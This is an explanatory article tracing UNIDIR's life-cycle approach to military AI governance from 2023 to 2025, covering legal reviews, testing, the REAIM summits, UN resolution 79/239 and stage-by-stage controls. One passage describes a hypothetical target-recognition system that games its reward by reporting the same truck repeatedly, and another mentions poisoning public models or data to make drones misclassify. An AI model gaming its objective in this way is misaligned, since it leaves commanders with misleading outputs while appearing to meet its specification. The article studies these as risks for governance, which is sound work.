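# UNIDIR's life-cycle approach to governing military AI

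## UNIDIR and the debate on military AI up to 2023

The life-cycle approach to military artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that a state should check and control an AI system at every stage, from the first decision to build or buy it until the armed forces retire it. A single check just before a system enters service can miss faults introduced earlier, for instance when engineers chose the data the system learned from. It also cannot cover later changes, such as when a contractor updates the software or a commander sends the system somewhere nobody tested it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has urged states to adopt this approach since 2024. Much of the reasoning was already in its 2023 reports, scattered among other concerns.

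### What UNIDIR is

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva, and one of the few policy institutes in the world that concentrate on disarmament. It relies on voluntary contributions, and its Security and Technology Programme handles work on AI. In early 2023 the programme's funders were Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft, according to *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023). Norway and South Korea had joined them by the time of the institute's 2025 road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). The list matters a little because the Netherlands and South Korea also organised the first of the summits that UNIDIR's researchers credit with widening the debate, and Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest in how governments treat AI. Each report carries a notice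 that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors.

UNIDIR does research, holds meetings and gives advice. In June 2023, for example, it brought together military, technical, legal and ethical experts for the *Innovations Dialogue 2023* (2023), a conference on how AI might affect land, naval and air warfare, with autonomous weapons as only one of the subjects. UNIDIR has no power to make rules, so its recommendations have effect only if states adopt them.

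### The engineering life cycle and the trouble with AI

UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) gives the general stages of an engineered system's life cycle as planning, development, implementation, operation and maintenance, and decommissioning. Decommissioning means taking a system out of service and dealing with its software, data and hardware so that they cause no later harm. An army lorry eventually rusts and its parts wear out. Software changes over time without decaying in that way, and UNIDIR points out that these changes affect when, why and how an army should retire it.

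Systems that learn from data fit the scheme even less well. They get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so poor data can make a system perform badly even when its code is correct. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023) describes data problems that continue after training, during operations, where sensors may be too few or data collection too slow to keep up with events on the ground.

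Many of these systems are also opaque, and even their developers may be unable to explain why a particular input produced a particular output. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that this "black box" quality, together with the systems' adaptiveness and dependence on context, makes it harder to judge whether a system deserves trust. It may sometimes also hamper investigations into alleged violations of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict may be fought. Opacity also causes problems in systems other than weapons. A mechanic who receives an unexplained recommendation to replace a part has no good way to dispute it, and Grand-Clément reports that experts worry people in that position will come to distrust the system or rely on it too much.

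Perhaps the clearest reason why one test is not enough is that AI systems are sensitive to context. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) uses the engineering term "brittleness" for a system that performs well within certain bounds and breaks outside them. A model may learn to recognise ships from thousands of images and still fail when the weather changes. Puscas also describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone trained on its own footage and on simulated flights. Its vision system fails over a cluttered border landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, a problem that a test over open ground would not have revealed, and the drone strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment.

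Systems can also change after they are tested, sometimes deliberately. Developers cannot always patch a weakness in a machine-learning model as they would in ordinary software, and often have to retrain the model instead. Puscas cites experts who compare this work to a game of whack-a-mole, because a defence against one attack may leave the model open to others or reduce its performance. After retraining, earlier test results no longer fully describe the system in use. The same is true of systems that keep learning in service, and for these there is no obvious point at which to test again.

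Outsiders can also introduce faults well before an army receives a system. Developers commonly reuse models that large companies have trained, and an attacker who plants malicious code in a public model may reach everyone who builds on it. An adversary may be able to make a spy drone misclassify its targets without touching the drone, by breaking into the manufacturer or altering public data the manufacturer relies on.

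The most instructive case in Puscas's report dates from 2003, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, the displays were confusing, and the crews' training did not match the system's complexity. People had noticed during operational training that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to the training protocols. Patriot was highly automated but did not learn from data, so the case proves nothing about machine learning as such. The fault was already known, so another test would not have helped much. The failure was in passing that knowledge from one stage to the next, which life-cycle management aims to fix through named checks and responsible people at each stage.

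### Two existing checks: legal review and technical testing

Armed forces already had procedures for assessing new systems. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, each party must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful to use. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. Engineers use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check whether a system works as specified and suits its intended military purpose.

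Those last two questions can have different answers. Puscas distinguishes the specification that designers build into a system from the one that its behaviour reveals in use. Suppose that designers reward a target-recognition system for each military truck it detects. The system may learn to circle over a small area and report the same truck repeatedly, because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. This satisfies the literal specification but is useless to a commander who needed a picture of the whole area. Developers find and fix many such failures during training, but Puscas thinks it unrealistic to expect them to prevent every one, especially as the technology grows more complex.

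Legal review and technical testing are also both necessary, because a weapon can pass every technical test and still be unlawful, and a lawyer can hardly judge the lawfulness of a system whose behaviour the engineers cannot describe. Both checks become less useful once the system or its use changes, which is why the case for repeating legal reviews gained support from 2024. Article 36 is further limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a program that forecasts demand for spare parts does not obviously fall into any of those categories.

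### Beyond autonomous weapons

That limit mattered in 2023 because UN diplomacy was similarly limited. States discussed military AI mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, and the group's talks centred on human control over the use of force. Other UN bodies were only beginning to take up the wider subject, and the Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023.

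Armed forces also had many other uses for AI. Grand-Clément drew on the literature, interviews and an expert workshop in October 2022 to list 18 "upstream" tasks, meaning those that come before a force selects and engages a target. Eight belong to command and control, seven to information management, two to logistics and one to training. They range from predicting when equipment will need maintenance to estimating collateral damage and recommending which weapon to use. For each task, the report describes what AI could already do and what experts thought feasible by about 2035. Grand-Clément notes that it does not show how far any army had adopted these tools.

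Software used for several upstream tasks, such as ranking targets or estimating civilian casualties, shapes an attack even if a person gives the final order. Grand-Clément found that experts' worries about such software, including opacity, poor data and loss of human skill, closely resembled those raised in the debate on autonomous weapons. She also suggests that decision makers may adopt upstream uses more readily because these are less visible and may therefore seem less controversial. If so, the systems that diplomats discussed least would spread fastest. She recommends that national policies and multilateral talks cover AI across all military tasks. The report does not use the term "life cycle", and it sorts the effects of AI by type, not by the stage at which they arise.

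Puscas comes closer to a life-cycle approach, although her report, which was intended to prepare the ground for confidence-building measures between states, also sorts risks by kind. It separates risks of the technology itself (safety failures, cyberattacks and mistakes in the interaction between people and machines) from risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). She mentions but does not adopt a scheme published that same year by two British research centres, which arranges AI risks by life-cycle stage, from design and training to long-term deployment. She does write, however, that safety faults can arise in development, testing and deployment, and that using AI in complex systems calls for adaptations "across the entire life cycle of AI", both in engineering and in the role that designers give to people. Her example is a fatal accident with a self-driving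 car in 2018. The car's design, fixed long before the journey, did not have it alert its safety driver when its vision system struggled to identify a threat, or detect that the driver was distracted.

Only Anand and Deng define the term. They compared the AI principles of 26 states, of which two, the United States and the United Kingdom, had written a set specifically for defence. From these and the principles of 11 intergovernmental organisations they drew up a common list, in which safety and security each apply "throughout the life cycle of an AI system". Twenty states had adopted a safety principle and 19 a security principle. A footnote, citing the UN's cultural organisation UNESCO, explains the life cycle as the activities from "research, design and development to deployment and use". This was UNIDIR's working definition in February 2023, and it left out retirement. The general engineering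 scheme ends with decommissioning, as UNIDIR's own advice later did. People still disagreed years later about what the phrase should include.

UN diplomats were also using the life-cycle idea in their narrower discussions of autonomous weapons. In its May 2023 report, which Puscas quotes, the experts' group on autonomous weapons declared that states must comply with international law "throughout the lifecycle of weapon systems" in this area. The steps it listed included proper training for human operators. The idea therefore appeared in a UN document before anyone at the UN applied it to military AI as a whole.

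### The Hague summit and the Political Declaration

The push to widen the subject came largely from outside the UN. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. "Military domain" here means the activities of armed forces, though states define its limits differently. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. At the summit, the Dutch foreign ministry also launched a commission, GC REAIM, to study the subject. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025.

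The governments present agreed on a Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts their number at 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts it at more than 60. The document is not legally binding, and Reuters reported that human rights experts and academics criticized it for this and for not addressing dangers such as AI-guided drones.

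The REAIM (2023) text never uses the words "life cycle". It comes closest where the signatories accept the need for close attention to "all stages of development, deployment and use". It is more specific about data. States should collect, use, share, archive and delete data in line with international law, and should have safeguards for data quality in place "from the early design phase onwards". The reference to deletion goes some way towards covering the end of a system's life, though the paragraph concerns only data. Elsewhere the signatories recognise that adopting AI too early, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm, and that adopting it too late may bring military disadvantage. The document invites states to develop national frameworks but does not specify how they should organise their checks. By March, a commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international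 studies in Singapore, was already summarising the text with a reference to the "entire life cycle of AI".

At the same summit, the United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. China preferred to work through the UN. By 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements, 32 states had signed up to the declaration. Later that month, Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47. The declaration adds no legal obligations. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that it extends beyond weapons to decision aids, intelligence tools and even payroll systems. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration.

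The declaration refers explicitly to the life cycle, as endorsing states should apply its ten measures "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle of military AI capabilities". Under one measure, states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of these capabilities "across their entire life-cycles", and use monitoring or similar processes to make sure that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. According to Steene and Jenks, testing should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are greater. Another measure is to have safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration lists legal reviews as one example of the steps states can take to keep their use of AI lawful.

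The declaration commits states to less than the phrase suggests. It does not define the life cycle, and none of its measures covers the orderly retirement of a system; switching off a misbehaving one is an emergency step. Oversight by senior officials covers development and deployment but, as Steene and Jenks point out, not use. Their model for this oversight is a US directive that requires senior review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Once a weapon is in service, the declaration relies on continued testing, trained personnel and appropriate care, and each state judges for itself how much is enough. The endorsing states planned to begin comparing their practices early in 2024.

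## 2024: life-cycle management becomes a priority and enters UN language

In March 2024 UNIDIR brought experts to the Bellagio Center in Italy for the first meeting of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a forum it runs in partnership with Microsoft. Most came from companies and the research community, and a few represented governments, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). They reviewed how armed forces were using AI and chose six subjects on which RAISE should develop guidance: building a shared knowledge base, building trust, the human element, data practices, life-cycle management, and destabilization, which covers arms races, proliferation and other ways AI might upset international security.

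Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, set out what each priority involves. Both work at UNIDIR and wrote this policy brief to support preparations for the second REAIM summit, which South Korea hosted in Seoul that September. The brief leans towards better management of military AI rather than bans, as one might expect given the many suppliers in the forum, but it also asks states to identify "red lines" and leaves open the possibility of a treaty.

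### The argument for life-cycle management

Life-cycle management takes up only two pages of the brief. Afina and Persi Paoli argue that different people can prevent different problems. An engineer can correct biased training data, for example, while only a commander can keep a system away from conditions its designers never considered. They want governments to work out who acts at each stage, what those people do and where someone could intervene. They expect this to address "the whole picture of risks and concerns", most of which they trace to accountability, responsibility and compliance.

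During development and testing, engineers should build in legal and ethical requirements "by design", so that lawyers are involved before the system is finished. The brief's section on data shows why this is difficult. Carrying a gun means different things in different cultures, so a model that learned to identify targets in one country may misjudge who is a lawful target in another. Lawyers would also have to turn broad rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, into requirements that engineers can test. The brief proposes a regularly updated manual for this.

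All this takes suppliers time and money before they can sell anything. Afina and Persi Paoli reply that irresponsible suppliers may lose customers, since a state that buys a badly made system risks breaching its own legal obligations. That incentive works only if buyers check what they are buying, and the brief offers no evidence that they do. A government at war may well care more about getting a system quickly than about checking how it was made.

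Armed forces also need to plan early for how a new system will fit with the older equipment around it. Connecting the two can give attackers new ways in or produce unintended effects. Forces may also come to depend on the new system, so the brief recommends redundancy (a backup that takes over when something fails), especially for systems that are too critical to fail or too costly to replace. It warns that such planning may be harder with off-the-shelf products and open-source AI. This is probably because other people made the main design choices long before the armed forces became involved.

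The brief calls the end of the life cycle "much underexplored". Without rules for this stage, an owner may dispose of an old system by passing it to someone else, which could spread military technology to places other states have tried to keep it from. The system's earlier use may also affect its behaviour in ways the new owner cannot foresee. Afina and Persi Paoli therefore want buyers and users to know how previous owners used the system.

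They make four recommendations:

- States, companies and researchers should adopt clear life-cycle policies, keep them up to date and preferably publish them.
- Procurement guidelines should explain what buyers and sellers owe each other, from development through to help after the sale.
- States and others should invest in training and awareness, so that the people involved know the requirements and have the means to meet them.
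- States should agree on shared processes for recognising systems that are near the end of their lives and for managing or replacing them, with export controls as one possible tool.

These are topics that others would still have to work out in detail. The brief does not list the stages of the life cycle or say who should be responsible at each, although its argument depends on both. The brief acknowledges that it "remains to be seen" how to turn the ideas into working rules. UNIDIR took up much of that task in its 2025 road map.

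### The case for repeating legal reviews

The brief is more precise about iterative legal review, in which a state repeats its legal review during a system's life. It starts from Article 36, which requires states to determine during a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption" whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Afina and Persi Paoli hold that this duty covers AI-enabled weapons. They add that an AI system's behaviour can change. The conclusion of an earlier review may then no longer hold, and they conclude that regular reviews "may be necessary" to keep the system lawful throughout its life cycle. They link this to Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them.

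The brief's section on data makes the point more strongly, saying that "one-off reviews will not be sufficient" because AI systems are "ever-learning". This applies particularly to systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. The section gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that improved by playing the board game Go against itself and beat a human professional in October 2015.

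AlphaGo is an awkward example because it finished learning before the match. Many other systems also stop learning once training ends, and then change only when someone retrains or updates them. A state could time its reviews to those changes. Reviewing on a fixed schedule makes more sense for systems that keep learning in service. A change of use is another reason to review a system, even one that has not itself changed, as the brief's remark about guns suggests.

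It is less clear how far the law already requires repeated review. Article 36 covers four activities, from study to adoption, which supports checking a weapon more than once before it enters service, but it mentions nothing after that. A duty to review a weapon already in use would have to rest on the word "new". If an update changes what the weapon does, the state has arguably adopted a new weapon and must review it again. But the article does not specify how big the change must be, and a model that shifts slightly with each retraining might never trigger a new review. Article 1 of the Conventions applies at all times but leaves states to choose their methods, so repeated review is a sensible way to meet that obligation but is not compulsory.

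"May be necessary" is therefore easier to defend than the firmer wording. Article 36 also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified. The brief separately recommends regular human rights impact assessments, which would consider privacy and freedom of expression in peacetime as well as in war. These assessments could cover surveillance software that Article 36 may not apply to.

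### Five regional consultations

While RAISE was getting started, the Netherlands, South Korea and their partners held five consultations between February and June 2024 to ask governments about their priorities for the Seoul summit. The consultation for Asia was in Singapore, the one for Africa was in Nairobi, and the one for Latin America and the Caribbean was in Santiago. States from South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia met in Istanbul, and those from Europe and North America met online.

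Each of the four in-person meetings followed a one-day forecasting exercise run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Participants worked through situations such as buying surveillance AI from abroad, or training police software on public databases and synthetic data. States then presented their national views on the main challenges, humanitarian law and next steps.

Afina attended all five meetings and reports on them in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. The report mostly describes what states in a region "generally" thought and seldom names or counts those states, so it shows the range of opinion better than it shows how many governments held each view.

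All regions agreed that states must uphold international law throughout the life cycle, starting with design. They also wanted the law to shape procurement, since many governments expect to buy military AI rather than build it. Afina notes that states with few resources would benefit from written guidance. Training people at every stage also had broad support. It would teach developers what the law requires and users what a system can and cannot do.

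The regions differed more over which checks to prioritise. Asian states stressed realistic monitoring and enforcement based on scientific evidence. They also insisted on robust acceptance tests, which a buyer runs before taking delivery, especially for off-the-shelf systems from abroad. Afina attributes this partly to geography, because a vessel far out at sea may have no communication link, leaving its software to cope with local conditions alone. At the Istanbul meeting, states worried about who would answer for a malfunction if a foreign company had built the system and nobody could trace the cause. African states put local context first and generally favoured a regional instrument over a detailed global one.

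In Latin America and the Caribbean, organised crime is a more pressing concern than war between states, so the organisers extended the Santiago meeting to policing and border security. Human rights law therefore received more attention there than in most other regions. Larger countries help small Caribbean states fight crime, often using AI, but disclose little about how they use it, a problem that purchasing rules would not solve. Some NATO members were interested in an alliance-level regulator that could enforce legal and ethical requirements and investigate independently.

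States disagreed most about what form any rules should take. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, others thought existing law was sufficient, and governments in Europe and North America were split between binding and voluntary rules. Money was another difficulty, as some armed forces have dedicated AI teams while many leave AI to staff who cover all new technology. Afina records no discussion of how to retire a system, which supports the brief's claim that the end of the life cycle gets too little attention.

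### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

The Seoul summit ended on 10 September 2024 with a non-binding Blueprint for Action. Unlike the Call to Action from The Hague, the Blueprint uses the phrase "life cycle". Its introduction calls on states to use military AI applications responsibly "throughout their entire life cycle" and in line with international law (REAIM, 2024). None of the twenty paragraphs that follow lists the stages of the life cycle.

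The participants also promised less than the phrase implies. They committed to further discussions on measures such as rigorous testing, continuous monitoring and national oversight, but not to the measures themselves. They encouraged "effective legal review procedures" but did not ask anyone to repeat a review. The Blueprint mentions deleting data, as the 2023 text did, but does not address retiring a system.

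Of the 96 countries that took part in the Seoul summit, 61 endorsed its blueprint, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). That is close to the total for The Hague, but China, which had endorsed the earlier text, did not endorse this one. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. India and Israel attended without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), which describes China's reasons as "likely" strategic. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board". Some headlines, including that of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), presented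 the dispute as being only about nuclear weapons, although human control over their use takes up only part of one paragraph in the blueprint.

### General Assembly resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN. The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, adopted their draft resolution on 6 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes as the Assembly's first on military AI.

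The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's record. The United States voted in favour, as did China, India and Israel, none of which had endorsed the Blueprint.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) requires little of states. In it, they affirm that international law applies to "matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle, which restates existing duties without adding any. The resolution does not require a state to check a system at any particular stage. States encourage one another to hold discussions and share good practice. They also ask the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons, and to report at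 the next session.

The resolution's preamble names eleven stages: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. This is wider than UNIDIR's 2023 working definition, which ended with use. The list is useful for showing how much the subject covers, but a defence ministry could not use it as a timetable. It puts sale and procurement after deployment and use, although an army normally buys a system before deploying it. The resolution does not explain how "use" differs from "operation", or "evaluation" from "testing". Maintenance and updating, the activities that matter most to the case for repeated legal review, are missing unless they count as part of operation.

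### How much of the wording came from UNIDIR

The list came from a resolution on civilian AI. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), in its draft of 11 March, lists the same eleven stages in the same order to describe AI "in the non-military domain". The United States introduced the text, according to a UN press release, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March. The UN was therefore using the list, including decommissioning, six months before UNIDIR's brief appeared.

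The phrase "life cycle" was also common by then, appearing in the US-led Political Declaration and the 2023 report on autonomous weapons. In September 2024, world leaders applied it to military AI in the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement on international cooperation that resolution 79/239 cites. Asian governments had met in Singapore on 27 February, before RAISE existed.

UNIDIR had access to the people involved. It held a second RAISE meeting from 4 to 6 September, just before the Seoul summit (UNIDIR, *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)*, 2024). On 24 October it presented RAISE to diplomats in New York, less than two weeks before the First Committee adopted the draft (UNIDIR, *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics*, 2024). These contacts may have helped keep the life cycle in diplomats' minds, but neither the Blueprint nor the draft cites the brief, and the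 Blueprint's long list of related initiatives omits RAISE. Neither document includes the brief's more distinctive proposals, such as procurement guidelines, iterative legal reviews and shared processes for retiring systems.

The only documented borrowing is UNIDIR's from the resolution. In May 2025, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) gave its own list of life-cycle phases and noted that these "align with" the resolution's. The list keeps the resolution's unusual order and ten of its eleven stages, leaving out only evaluation.

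## 2025: what the approach asks for at each stage

By early 2025 UNIDIR had a list of life-cycle stages but had said little about what should happen at each one. In July it filled in much of this with a ten-step road map for governing military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) addresses one step to UN member states, two to regional bodies, and seven to national governments and defence organisations. For each step it sets out who should act, what they should do and why. Persi Paoli and colleagues also submitted a version to the UN, where the Secretary-General was collecting views under resolution 79/239.

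The first step is a UN process in which states could agree on principles, voluntary norms and ways to build confidence, such as telling one another about accidents and near misses. Steps 2 and 3 are talks within and between regions. The national steps are a strategy for AI in defence (step 4), review bodies (5), transparency and accountability (6), good data (7), life-cycle management (8), training (9) and revised operational guidelines (10).

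Step 8, "Adopt a life-cycle management approach", is for defence organisations and contractors, and is the only step that names contractors. Both are to assess and reduce risks continuously, from design to decommissioning, and to write this practice into policies, strategies or guidelines. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect repeated checks to make failures in the field less likely and to keep people accountable for as long as a system is in use. Lessons from one system can also improve the next, and careful retirement makes it harder for armed groups to get hold of old systems. These reasons are sensible, but step 8 gives no evidence from a force that has tried the approach.

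The step is also short, and it names controls for most stages without specifying who would operate them. Some of the answers are in the other national steps, and more are in a note that two of the road map's authors had published in May.

### Eight mechanisms that armed forces already have

In that note, Persi Paoli and Afina examine what they call "tactical governance", meaning the internal rules and procedures through which defence organisations already manage their equipment, not battlefield tactics. They chose the subject partly because new treaties are currently hard to negotiate, and partly because armed forces need help turning existing law into daily practice. They present eight mechanisms, roughly in life-cycle order.

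| Mechanism | Stage at which it acts | What it could do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies and ethical principles | All stages, from before design | Set requirements that an ethics board can check early |
| Targeted funding | Research and development | Reward reliable, explainable systems with prizes and grants |
| Procurement rules | Design, testing and purchase | Make safety and transparency conditions of a contract |
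| Military doctrine | Development and use | Define the role of AI and its limits |
| Operating procedures, logs and after-action reviews | Use | Tell staff how to run, record and learn from a system |
| Rules of engagement | Use | Limit where, when and on whose authority a system acts |
| Training | Development and use | Teach staff when to trust a system and when to doubt it |
| Rules on retirement, sale and transfer | End of life | Stop old systems causing harm in new hands |

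A ministry can start using these mechanisms without waiting for an international agreement, and its staff already know them. France, for example, has had a permanent defence ethics committee since January 2020. But Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that the mechanisms are stronger in some states than in others, and that states align them only where doing so brings a military advantage. Outsiders may also be unable to check them, since doctrine is often secret. The note suggests publishing short, unclassified summaries.

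A companion note, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), mentions several of the same tools and suggests that each state make one body responsible for coordinating oversight. The model for this is the European Union's AI Act, which gives national authorities separate, defined roles in supervising civilian AI.

### The controls, stage by stage

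**Design.** Step 8 calls for design choices that favour compliance with the law. An engineer might choose a simpler model whose output an operator can question. While the project is still a concept, an ethics board of lawyers, ethicists and experienced officers can ask how it will deal with bias. Step 5 would add a permanent steering committee in the ministry. Under step 7, defence organisations should collect representative data, verify and protect it, and know where it came from. Later reviewers can use the board's advice and the record of data sources to see what people knew at the start. These controls should catch a system that has an unlawful purpose or was trained on data that does not match the places where it will operate.

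**Testing during development.** TEVV should find out whether the system works outside the conditions it was trained for. Persi Paoli and Afina want testers to look for bias, try to fool the system and assess whether people can understand its outputs. The road map does not settle whether the contractor or the armed forces should do this. A contractor has a reason to choose easy tests, so a careful buyer would repeat the important ones. Under Step 9, the people who will use the system should also learn how testers set up the trials, which benchmarks they used and what they found.

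Step 5 also provides for legal review, which should "possibly" be repeated, at development and again before deployment. This is weaker than UNIDIR's 2024 brief, which called for regular reviews throughout a system's life.

**Procurement.** A procurement agency has most influence before it signs a contract. It can require a risk assessment, favour the safer bid and refuse a system it cannot audit. Under Step 9, it would also write training requirements into the contract. If the system later falls short, the contract and the supplier's test records show what the supplier promised. Persi Paoli and Afina also propose standard safety certificates, modelled on military specifications for software and cybersecurity. A small country buying an off-the-shelf product may have little power to demand any of this, but it could benefit from a certificate that larger buyers had already insisted on.

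**Use.** Once a system is in service, commanders and operators take over most of the work. Under step 8, the system should be monitored and people should have a way to override it. Under step 10, operating procedures should explain how. Several armies already have detailed drone procedures for lost signals and emergency landings. Similar procedures for AI could prescribe checks before each mission, name who may switch the system on and explain when to take manual control.

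Rules of engagement can add firmer limits. They might let software flag a target but require a person to confirm it before a lethal attack, or confine an autonomous system to a set area and time. They could also allow such a system to act without a person in the loop in an emergency, such as a drone swarm attack on a warship, if a more senior officer authorises it.

Step 6 provides the evidence through detailed logs and reports of malfunctions up the chain of command. Persi Paoli and Afina would have the system generate its own audit trail while the operations room records the orders people give. Investigators could then compare the two. These controls should catch malfunctions and misuse, but an override works only if the operator notices that something is wrong. Training therefore has to address both automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, and the opposite habit of ignoring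 it.

**Updates.** Step 8 lists updates as a stage but gives no control specific to them, which makes this its weakest part. GC REAIM, the Global Commission launched at the Hague summit, is more specific in *Responsible by Design*. It recommends a repeatable validation process, with checks after significant updates, and an audit trail that records software patches, model settings and training data. Operational-level commanders would oversee updates, which would follow further reviews. The purpose is to catch changes that fix one problem but create another.

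**Retirement.** Governments should decide in advance how to take a system out of service. Records of its performance and updates help them judge when to do so. Persi Paoli and Afina argue that before selling or donating an old system, a defence organisation should vet the transfer for security, then retrain and revalidate the system to deal with any biases left over from its first deployment. It should also keep safeguards against unauthorised changes. Otherwise the system may fail its new owner at a critical moment, or an adversary may take it apart to learn how it works.

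### An invented example: a faulty update

A hypothetical tool flags vehicles in drone images as possible military targets, and an analyst checks each flag before anyone acts on it. When the army buys the tool, it wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. After the contractor updates the software to work with a new camera, the rate rises to 5%. In an area with 10,000 civilian vehicles, the tool now produces 500 false flags instead of 200.

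Suppose the area also contains 100 military vehicles, and both versions flag all of them. The update then reduces the share of correct flags from one in three (100 of 300) to one in six (100 of 600), and the analyst has twice as many images to check. If the analyst wrongly accepts one in ten false flags, the number of civilian vehicles passed on as targets rises from 20 to 50.

The best time to catch this is before the update reaches the field. Testers could run both versions on the same kind of trial, using images from the new camera, and compare the results. The trial also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. With only 100 civilian vehicles, testers would expect about two false flags from the old version and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 vehicles, they would expect about 20 and 50, a difference unlikely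 to be due to chance.

If the army skips this test, its logs may still reveal the fault. Analysts would be rejecting 450 flags instead of 180, and an after-action review could link the increase to the update if the log records which version was running. The log would still understate the problem, because the 50 false flags that analysts accept look the same as correct ones. An operating procedure could require the unit to stop using the tool when rejections pass a set limit. Human confirmation stops many mistakes but does not reveal their cause, and an incident report might come only after an attack on a civilian vehicle.

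Now suppose the army reviewed only the original version. Its lawyers approved a tool with a 2% false-alarm rate and assumed that analysts could check every flag properly. After the update, the rate may be higher and analysts may no longer be able to keep up. IHL sets no maximum false-alarm rate, so 5% is not automatically unlawful, but nobody has checked whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The commander still plans around the 2% figure. After a mistaken attack, investigators might blame an analyst for an error that the update made much more likely.

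### The Red Cross expert's case

On 26 June 2025 Afina moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, where Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued for life-cycle management. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), Drew's main argument was that risks compound. Developers might train a system for distributing aid on data from rich countries, then test it somewhere unlike the place where aid workers will use it. In the field it may exclude the people who most need help. A check at the end cannot undo all of this, because the system has already been trained on the wrong data and passed the wrong tests.

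Drew applied the same reasoning to opacity. If a developer chooses a complex proprietary model when a simpler one would do, neither the organisation that buys it nor the staff who have to answer to the people affected can explain its decisions.

The examples were hypothetical and came from humanitarian aid, so they show how errors could build up, but not how often they do in armed forces. The reasoning still applies to the vehicle tool, whose faulty update would have passed a test that used images from the old camera.

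Drew also warned that life-cycle management can become a conveyor belt, with people ticking off each stage without enough evidence that the system suits its purpose. Reusing the system elsewhere then compounds the earlier mistakes. UNIDIR warns against "one-time checkboxes", but its road map is still open to this danger because it does not define what a system must achieve to pass from one stage to the next.

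### The Global Commission's version

The commission released *Responsible by Design* on 24 September 2025, according to HCSS, the Hague research centre that acts as its secretariat. Persi Paoli and Afina were among the commission's expert advisers, but only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report's contents. UNIDIR's influence is easier to trace in this report than in the Seoul Blueprint or resolution 79/239. The report cites the 2024 brief on the life-cycle approach and on decommissioning, and the May 2025 note on operating procedures and the limits of updates.

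It takes its nine stages from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers:

1. before development
2. research and development
3. procurement
4. TEVV
5. training and human-system integration
6. political and strategic considerations
7. operational command
8. tactical employment
9. review, reuse or retirement

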